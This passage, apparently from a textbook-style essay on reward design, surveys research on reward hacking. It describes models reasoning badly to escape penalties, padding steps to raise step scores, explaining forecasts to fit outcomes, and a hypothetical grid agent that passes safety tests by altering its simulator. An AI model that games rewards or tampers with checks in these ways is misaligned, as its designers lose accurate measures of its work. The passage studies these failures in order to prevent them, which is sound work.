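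*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The researchers used their step-trained reward model to choose among many solutions written by a stronger language model, and its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large step-trained model. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers think this is because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, which makes credit assignment easier.

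These results show that a judge trained on step-level labels is good at choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results whether the judge stays good when a model trains against it.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Later work found the same gap in models trained with reinforcement learning on answers alone. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model tested on a mathematics competition. The chance that at least one of its answers was right kept growing with the number of tries. When the reasoning also had to be valid, the chance was much lower and levelled off at around 64 tries. Multiple-choice questions can also reward bad reasoning, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.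 *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model trained on such questions could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

Whether answer-only rewards favour good reasoning is disputed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues, as its title states, that they give no such guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that they favour it implicitly. The two positions are compatible, as a short derivation from GRPO's formula shows. Let $c$ be the share of answers with correct reasoning, $a$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a rewarded answer, and $b$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned answer is

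$$(1-c)(a-b).$$

This is positive whenever $a>b$, so training favours correct reasoning on average, but the effect can be weak when $a$ and $b$ are close. In mathematics, $a$ might be 1 and $b$ 0.1, a difference of 0.9. For the trades above, the difference is only 0.1, and if half the analyses are sound, 45% of the profitable trades still come from poor analyses. In a rising market, buying whatever rose last month might make money 60% of the time, in which case $b$ would exceed $a$ and rewarding profit would train the model to stop analysing.

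### The three checks in Trade-R1

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Trade-R1* by checking the model's reasoning. Their 8-billion-parameter language model picks shares based on a day's Chinese financial news and one of 15 investment styles, such as "dividend detective". The market part of the reward, $r$, is the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days minus trading costs and the CSI 300 index's return.

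The news runs to about 30,000 tokens, too much for a judge to check reliably. A search program therefore first finds the passages that mention the chosen shares and keeps the most relevant. Another language model then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- factuality, for whether the passages support the reasoning;
- deduction, for whether the decision follows from the reasoning;
- consistency, for whether the decision fits the passages.

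Their average is the reasoning score $s$. Sun and colleagues tested two ways of combining it with profit. The additive reward is $r+2s$, so better reasoning earns the same bonus whatever the market does. The multiplicative reward is

$$\begin{cases}r\,(0.5+s)&\text{if }r>0,\\ r\,(2-s)&\text{if }r\le0.\end{cases}$$

Good reasoning increases gains and reduces losses. The researchers trained the model with standard GRPO on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it from July to October 2025. They also tested it on US shares, without training it on any US data. The table gives total returns, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets.

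| Model | Chinese return | Chinese reasoning score | US return | US reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% (2.6) | 0.90 | 16.9% (4.0) | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6% (1.8) | 0.44 | 12.6% (1.2) | 0.66 |
| Additive | 39.4% (1.2) | 0.96 | 11.4% (2.8) | 0.76 |
| Multiplicative | 37.8% (1.7) | 0.97 | 15.3% (4.3) | 0.78 |

The most convincing result is that the reasoning score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 under profit-only training. The judge's scores did not affect that model's reward, so the fall is good evidence that rewarding profit alone disconnected its explanations from its choices.

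The other two trained models' high scores are weaker evidence, because training rewarded them for this same score. In the US, the multiplicative model scored about the same as the untrained model, so the check seems to have preserved the original quality of reasoning there without improving it.

The check also did not clearly improve returns. On the Chinese test, the multiplicative reward beat profit-only training by 0.1 percentage points. On the US test, it led by 2.7 points, about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, but the untrained model beat every trained version. Sun and colleagues present the US result as superior generalisation, but this is true only relative to the other trained models.

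The figures in brackets also leave out most of the effect of luck, because they show only how much results vary between runs over the same four months. Those months contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, and both indices rose strongly during them. The Chinese index had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31, higher than all four models in the table, and its largest fall was 4.2%, compared with 12.0% for the multiplicative version. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method over full market cycles.

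The results depend heavily on the judge. In a further experiment, when the judge read the full news instead of selected passages, the trained model returned only 26.5% on the Chinese test, less than the untrained model.

### What the multiplicative reward pays for

The formula has a fault of its own, which the following derivation brings out. With a perfect reasoning score, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and losses by 1. Suppose a trade is equally likely to beat the index by $x$ or trail it by $x$, so that it's worth nothing on average. Its average reward is

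$$\tfrac12x(0.5+s)-\tfrac12x(2-s)=(s-0.75)\,x.$$

Above a score of 0.75, the agent gets a higher average reward by choosing more volatile shares, as it would with any convex reward. At $s=1$, a trade that is equally likely to gain or lose 10 percentage points has an average reward of 2.5. If the trade wins only 45% of the time, it loses 1 point on average but still has an average reward of 1.25. The average reward is negative only if the trade wins less than 40% of the time.

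Sun and colleagues argue that the multiplicative reward reduces noise because a lucky gain with no good reason behind it counts for only half. Their argument leaves out losses, which count double when the reasoning is equally weak. For the trade above, the standard deviation of the reward is $1.25x$ at every value of $s$, compared with $x$ for plain profit.

GRPO may cancel the incentive to take risks. If half the answers in a group pick the volatile share and the rest match the index, dividing by the standard deviation makes a gain and a loss count equally again. The formula's fault therefore might not appear in the trained model. The multiplicative version had the largest fall on the Chinese test, but the additive version's was almost the same, so the results don't show whether the fault affected training. A safer formula would multiply gains by $0.5+0.5s$ and losses by $1.5-0.5s$. Better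 reasoning would still raise the reward, and a perfect score would leave the true profit or loss unchanged.

### Escaping a loss by reasoning badly

Sun and colleagues had a good reason to treat gains and losses differently. The simplest way to combine the result $r$ with the reasoning score $s$ is to multiply them, but this rewards worse reasoning on losing trades. When $r$ is −10, lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the reward from −10 to −2. The model cannot know the result when it writes its reasoning, but it can learn which kinds of trade tend to lose and give worse reasons for those.

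They found such a gap, which they call penalty evasion, when they tested this reward. The average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, whereas the version with separate formulas still scored 0.966 on losing trades. Part of the gap could have another cause, since badly reasoned trades may lose more often. But the formula clearly creates the incentive, which arises whenever a designer multiplies a quality score by a reward that can be negative.

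### Approving one step at a time

A judge can also assess an action by where it is likely to lead. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes training an agent to maximise, at each step, only

$$r^I_t+r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards earlier actions. The overseer supplies all the foresight, so the agent has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer wouldn't understand or approve.

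In ordinary reinforcement learning, the pump-and-dump agent's profit from the final sale reinforces the purchases that pushed up the price. Under this method, each purchase earns only its own immediate reward and approval, and an overseer who sees no good reason to buy can withhold approval. But if the immediate reward is based on the latest market value of the agent's holdings, a purchase that pushes up the price is still rewarded immediately. *MONA* accepts trading reward hacking over many steps for hacking within one step, arguing that the latter is easier to deal with.

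The drawback is that the agent can't be much more far-sighted than its overseer. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip, where anyone can measure power consumption but only an expert can judge a single layout decision. The overseer must also give approval before the result is known, or the approval becomes another reward for the outcome.

### Explaining what happened to happen

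Models trained to forecast past events can learn reasons that merely fit the results. Suppose a company cuts its prices and its shares rise. Training then reinforces the answers that predicted a rise, along with arguments such as "lower prices will win customers". If the shares had fallen, it would have reinforced arguments such as "lower prices show weak demand". Neither result shows which argument was better, and a model that has seen many such cases may learn to give a confident argument for whichever forecast it makes.

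Xu and colleagues note that a coherent explanation may not reflect the reasoning that led to a forecast, and that the mismatch is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known.

Lee and colleagues suggest having a language model judge the reasoning, or asking the forecaster related questions. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win could also forecast whether the candidate will lead the October polls. A proper scoring rule can score each answer separately, so an explanation that fits only the main result earns less. To avoid outcome bias, a model judging the reasoning should see only what was known when the forecast was made.

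A designer can test the judge by asking the model to argue for both a rise and a fall from the same evidence. If both arguments get high marks, the judge is probably rewarding fluency. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses another check, in which a second model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. This shows whether the reasoning supports the answer, though the first model may still have chosen its answer before writing the reasoning.

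*Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, trains models without using rewards from the market. The models learn from multiple-choice questions based on textbooks and past markets, with worked reasoning that a committee of AI models has verified. They did better than other open models and came close to leading ones in tests that included a simulation of trading over time. This method keeps the market's luck out of the reward but lets in any error the committee's models share.

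### Filter, bonus or audit

A filter suits a judge that can spot bad reasoning but cannot rank good reasoning finely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares two uses of step scores: selecting which answers a model learns from, and adding the average step score to the reward. Filtering gave higher accuracy. When the average was added to the reward, the answers lost nearly all their variety and kept getting longer, because the model had learned to pad them with repetitive steps. Padding raises the average. If eight steps score 0.9 and two bad ones score 0.2, the average is 0.76, but adding 20 trivial steps at 0.99 raises it to 0.91. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead, so extra steps could never raise the overall score.

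When a filter rejects trading answers for bad reasoning, the designer should give them all the same low reward, below the reward for any likely loss. If the designer discards them instead, a losing trade with bad reasoning gets no penalty, even though a losing trade with good reasoning does.

A bonus makes sense when the judge can check something definite, such as a formal proof or a quotation from a source. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model that correctly judges a statement true but submits a failed proof is rewarded for the judgement but not the proof, though the system doesn't check every sentence of its reasoning. A bonus can also help early in training, when successes are rare. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested one on agents that edit video. With a fixed bonus for good steps, 44.1% of attempts were cut off before finishing, compared with 0.3% under a reward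 for results alone. Reducing the bonus to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. On three kinds of task, the agents then did about as well as those trained on results alone. On the fourth, they improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for those trained on results alone.

If the judge is easy to persuade, or its scores poorly predict later results, the designer should use it only for an audit and keep its score out of the reward. At least one of these conditions holds in most trading. Trade-R1's judge can confirm that a company's profits rose and that the model bought its shares for that reason, but it can't confirm whether the share price already reflected the news. Sun and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have taught their model to fool the judge. A designer who trains on one judge's score should use a different judge for the audit.

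## Limiting how far an agent can exploit a flawed reward

Even a carefully designed reward is usually wrong somewhere, so the designer has to decide how hard the agent should optimise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that when a language model trains on a reward learned from human preferences, the learned reward can keep rising while people's real preference for the answers levels off or falls. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

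### Why a good proxy stops working

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the cars drive like people, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But an agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving did not reveal this flaw in the proxy.

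Suppose a starting policy does three kinds of work.

| Work | Share of the time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Trick | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The proxy and true rewards are strongly correlated (0.83), but a policy that maximises the proxy always uses the trick. This raises the average proxy reward from 0.52 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 0.49 to −1.

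### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. (Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, by contrast, counts any reversal between two policies.)

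Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $\pi_0$ the base policy and $J$ the expected return, scaled as an average per step. For any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the same measure for the proxy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures $\mu$,

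$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1,$$

which is zero if the policies behave identically and large if the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did.

In the example, always doing good work has a divergence of 1, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.45 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.98. Always using the trick has a divergence of 99, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.1 standard deviations. The actual loss is 2.9.

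This suggests maximising the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The best policy in the example then does good work 94.5% of the time and uses the trick 5.5%, which gives a true reward of 0.89.

To find $r$, the designer has to measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. A sample of 50 cases has a 60% chance of containing no trick. If it contains none, the correlation would look perfect and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

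### Penalising where the agent ends up

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Over many steps, small changes in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose a base policy gives slightly too much insulin half the time and slightly too little the other half, and a new policy gives too little 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per decision, but after 100 decisions, low doses outnumber high ones by at least 20 in 54% of cases, compared with 3% under the base policy. A penalty on the occupancy measure would reflect the resulting change in blood sugar. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs.

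The KL divergence also rises slowly as a behaviour gets rarer in the base policy. If a policy always uses a trick that the base policy used 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6. If the base policy used the trick once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8. The chi-squared divergence rises from 99 to about a million between the same two cases.

The researchers compared the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other settings. One agent set pandemic restrictions under a proxy that left out their political downsides. Another gave insulin under a proxy that put too much weight on its price. A chatbot learned from a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. A robot watering tomatoes earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appeared to be watered from there. The researchers estimated the difference in occupancy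 by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Policy or penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
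| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Elsewhere, occupancy penalties did better, most clearly for insulin, where action penalties brought no improvement over the base policy. But an occupancy penalty that compared only states, not actions, scored −2.18 on traffic, worse than the action penalties. These results also use the best weight for each penalty, judged by the true reward, which a designer often can't measure. The occupancy and chi-squared penalties did, however, work well over a wider range of weights.

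### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even if the policy hardly changes. The proxy is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows, and a light tail otherwise.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do limited harm. If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, answers with a proxy score of 10 have an average true reward of 5. Kwa and colleagues prove that if both tails are light and $V$ has no upper limit, the true reward also rises without limit as the designer weakens the penalty.

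Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. A new policy that produces them in 1% of answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by about 20 with a KL divergence of 0.08. Producing errors above a million in one answer in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015. If the tail shrank like $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 17.

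Whenever the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. The true reward need not improve, because nearly all the answers stay the same. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the learning process.

This matters in trading, where market returns have heavy tails and recorded profits can contain extreme errors. A misplaced decimal point in a price history might create a false hundredfold gain, which an agent could exploit with one unusual purchase. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail but, as Kwa and colleagues warn, would also hide the size of real gains and losses. Correcting the price data avoids that problem, but it only works for errors the designer can find.

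They also examined two open reward models for language. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its results on random strings of text were less clear. A search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.24, compared with a usual 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

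Light tails alone don't explain why KL penalties work, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. Suppose errors are large in both directions for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why too much optimisation against a learned reward reduced true performance in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

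A chi-squared penalty is safer against some heavy tails. In the example with probability $1/t^2$, the divergence is about 100 for both policies, so exploiting more extreme errors doesn't reduce the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences, limits how much the reward can inflate. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. Their guarantee covers tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$, including heavy ones with $\theta$ below 1, but not power laws. If the error exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, even the chi-squared divergence needed for a fixed gain would approach zero as the policy exploited more extreme errors.

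### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer can also stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a geometric argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain when to stop. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. The proxy return rises fastest in one direction through this solid and the true return in another, with an angle $\theta$ between them.

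Training on a flawed reward can go wrong in the same way as a hiker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points northeast. At first, each step also leads north. Then the hiker reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east and follows it because it still leads partly northeast. Every 100 metres along the wall takes the hiker 42 metres further northeast but 34 metres back south. Similarly, once training reaches the limit of what policies can do, increasing the flawed reward further can reduce progress towards the intended goal.

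The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert\tilde R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the part of the proxy that affects how it ranks policies. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour. On the wall it is 0.42, below $\sin 45°\approx0.71$, so the hiker stops. But if the true goal had been east, also 45 degrees from the compass direction, stopping would have given up 94 metres of progress for every 100 walked. The rule protects against the worst true reward within the angle, so it often stops too soon for the actual one.

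In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on the angle. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards, but a designer would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection.

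### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's score when its value is uncertain:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{estimated value}}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between five value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement between three simulated human raters. The other symbols are weights.

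On a small grid with a goal worth 10 and a trap that appeared to be worth 4, ordinary Q-learning entered the trap about 16 times per episode, and the new method almost never did. The true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, but an agent that never reached the goal or the trap would also score −4.0, because each of the episode's 40 steps subtracts 0.1. In a larger test, the method reduced visits to traps by 93.6%.

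The method assumes that rewards are most uncertain where they are most wrong, and this was built into the experiment. Two of the raters were equally noisy everywhere, but the third had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the trap and 0.2 elsewhere. When Singha removed the raters' disagreement from the formula, the agent still made only 4 trap visits, so the value estimates also helped keep it away. Neither signal would help if all the raters and estimates shared the same mistake. Training also took two to three times as much computation.

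The formula goes wrong when values are negative, because greater uncertainty then raises the score. Multiplying a trading loss by a reasoning score causes a similar problem. A designer of a trading agent would have to subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of using this formula.

### Very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that almost any fixed outcome-based reward leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and passes the tests by changing the simulator, which an incompetent agent could not do.

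They compare two benchmarks. One is the best average result from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is the result when a fully capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to those wishes. A catastrophe is a result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

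$$\frac1p\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger,\epsilon\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $\epsilon$ is the average result of optimising the unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between two coins with those chances of heads. The number $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits. A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit.

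The proof assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment, and that the agent then finds the best policy for that reward. It also assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of any other, and of which outcomes the agent can reach. The second assumption is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one.

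Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that $p$ stays tiny, but they assume a deterministic environment in which the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. A capable agent might reliably achieve some version of "the grid keeps running" without being able to achieve all of them. If $p$ for that group were 0.9, the minimum would fall to about 4.4 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out a safe simple reward, though this wouldn't prove that any simple reward is safe. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the argument applies to systems that stop learning before deployment, as many current ones do.

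They propose limiting the agent's capability. They prove that if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any nonzero amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimisation improve on the harmless benchmark. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable strength exists but doesn't help a designer find it, and behaviour may change abruptly as capability grows.

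### The price of restraint

Keeping an agent close to its starting policy prevents some improvements as well as exploits. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and insulin tests, training with the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the starting policy that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic test, it achieved only 11%. The agent also keeps many of the starting policy's faults, so improving that policy may help more than improving the penalty.

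Whether limiting the agent is worthwhile depends on how bad the exploit would be. If a designer gives up 10% of the reward every time to prevent a drop that happens 19.3% of the time, the drop has to average more than half the reward before the limit raises the average reward. That makes the limit a poor choice for a system that recommends films, but it may be a good choice for one that gives insulin.

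Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward while the agent works, as people give feedback on its actions and answer its questions about outcomes it is unsure of. This could allow more improvement than a fixed limit. But people have to notice a fault before the agent does something irreversible, so a designer may still need to limit the agent while people check its work.

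## Testing a reward before, during and after training

Restraining an agent limits the damage from undiscovered faults in its reward. Testing can find some of those faults before they cause damage, and the tests that take the least work don't require training an agent.

### Scoring hand-written policies

Before training, the designer can write a few simple policies whose correct ranking is obvious and score them with the reward code. The set should include a good policy, one that does nothing, and one for each way of cheating the designer can think of. The table below lists four trading policies with invented monthly averages in dollars. The true objective is profit after costs, and the last three columns are candidate rewards.

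| Policy | Profit after costs | Profit before costs | Months with a profit | Profit after costs minus a risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trader | 200 | 300 | 60% | −50 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Constant trader | −400 | 500 | 20% | −700 |
| Crash insurer | −50 | −50 | 99% | −150 |

Each candidate reward gives its highest score to a different wrong policy. If the lazy policy scores highest, training will probably produce an agent that does nothing, as happened with the market makers that stopped trading. If a cheating policy scores highest, a capable agent will probably find it. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited would have failed this test, because they scored a crash above staying parked.

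The scores have to be averaged over enough simulated episodes to include rare losses. The crash insurer pays out in 1% of months, so a single simulated year has an 89% chance of containing no payouts, which would make the insurer look profitable. The test also can't reveal a cheat that nobody thought of.

### Comparing the reward with an expert's rankings

A designer who doesn't know the subject well can ask an expert to rank examples of behaviour, then check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient,

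$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the expert. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided the examples in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

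In their example, a completed drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that completes 90% of its drives and crashes on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while the expert would rather stay parked. The reward ranks five of the six possible pairs in the same order as the expert, which gives a coefficient of 4/6, or 0.67. But the remaining pair determines whether the car should drive at all, so the designer should look at the individual pairs as well as the coefficient. A crash penalty above 90 would make the reward rank the parked car higher, as the expert does.

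This example describes the risky car by the odds of its possible outcomes rather than by the result of a single drive. When outcomes are noisy, the expert should likewise compare policies or stated odds, so that outcome bias doesn't affect the ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they had the coefficient. A real expert's ranking would probably help less, because the "expert" ranking in this test came from the task's true score and contained no human mistakes.

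A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a moon-landing reward. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five people, and the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, although it is just significant at the usual threshold in the paper's one-sided rank test. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Anyone who tunes a reward that often should check the final version on pairs that weren't used for tuning, because weights can overfit the expert's examples.

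### What trial and error does to a reward

Designers usually train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Serena Booth and colleagues, 2023) shows, using the same kind of grid world, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat, that this practice can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm and its settings. A reward that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another, so good behaviour in the designer's own tests doesn't show that the reward describes the task correctly.

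They also watched experienced practitioners design rewards. Many scored each situation by how good it was on its own, but an agent maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer decides that being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good and gives it 0.9 per step. An agent can then stay beside the water forever and collect that reward without eating. Fetching food means walking through states that score less, so it can easily give a lower total. Testing the hand-written lazy policy would expose this fault in seconds.

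A designer who uses trial and error can check the final reward by training an agent on it with a second algorithm and different settings. It is also useful to count the versions tried, because the number affects how impressive the final result is.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already trusts one reward may want to know how far another departs from it, for example after simplifying the code. Comparing their values directly is misleading because rewards with different values can favour the same policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that avoids this problem without training a policy.

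EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), it replaces a reward $r$ with

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the designer chooses. If $r$ contains a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, every part of it cancels in this sum. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance,

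$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of distribution. The earlier proxy gave poor work 0, good work 1 and a trick 2, when the trick was truly worth −1. If the trick makes up 1% of the sample, the correlation is 0.83 and the distance is 0.29. If the three kinds of work are equally common, the correlation is −0.5 and the distance is 0.87. A designer should therefore include unusual behaviour in the sample, since training may make it common.

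In the experiments of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's conversion step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate. EPIC also needs a trusted reward to compare against, which a designer starting from scratch doesn't have.

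### Tracking the true objective during training

Once training starts, the designer should measure the true objective separately from the reward, on episodes that the agent doesn't learn from. This can be done with an expensive method, such as a full accounting of costs or expert review, because it only has to cover a sample. Comparing how the reward and the true objective change during training helps to identify the fault.

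| Reward in training | Reward on new episodes | True objective on new episodes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | No fault visible yet |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The agent is exploiting the reward |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The agent has memorised its training data |
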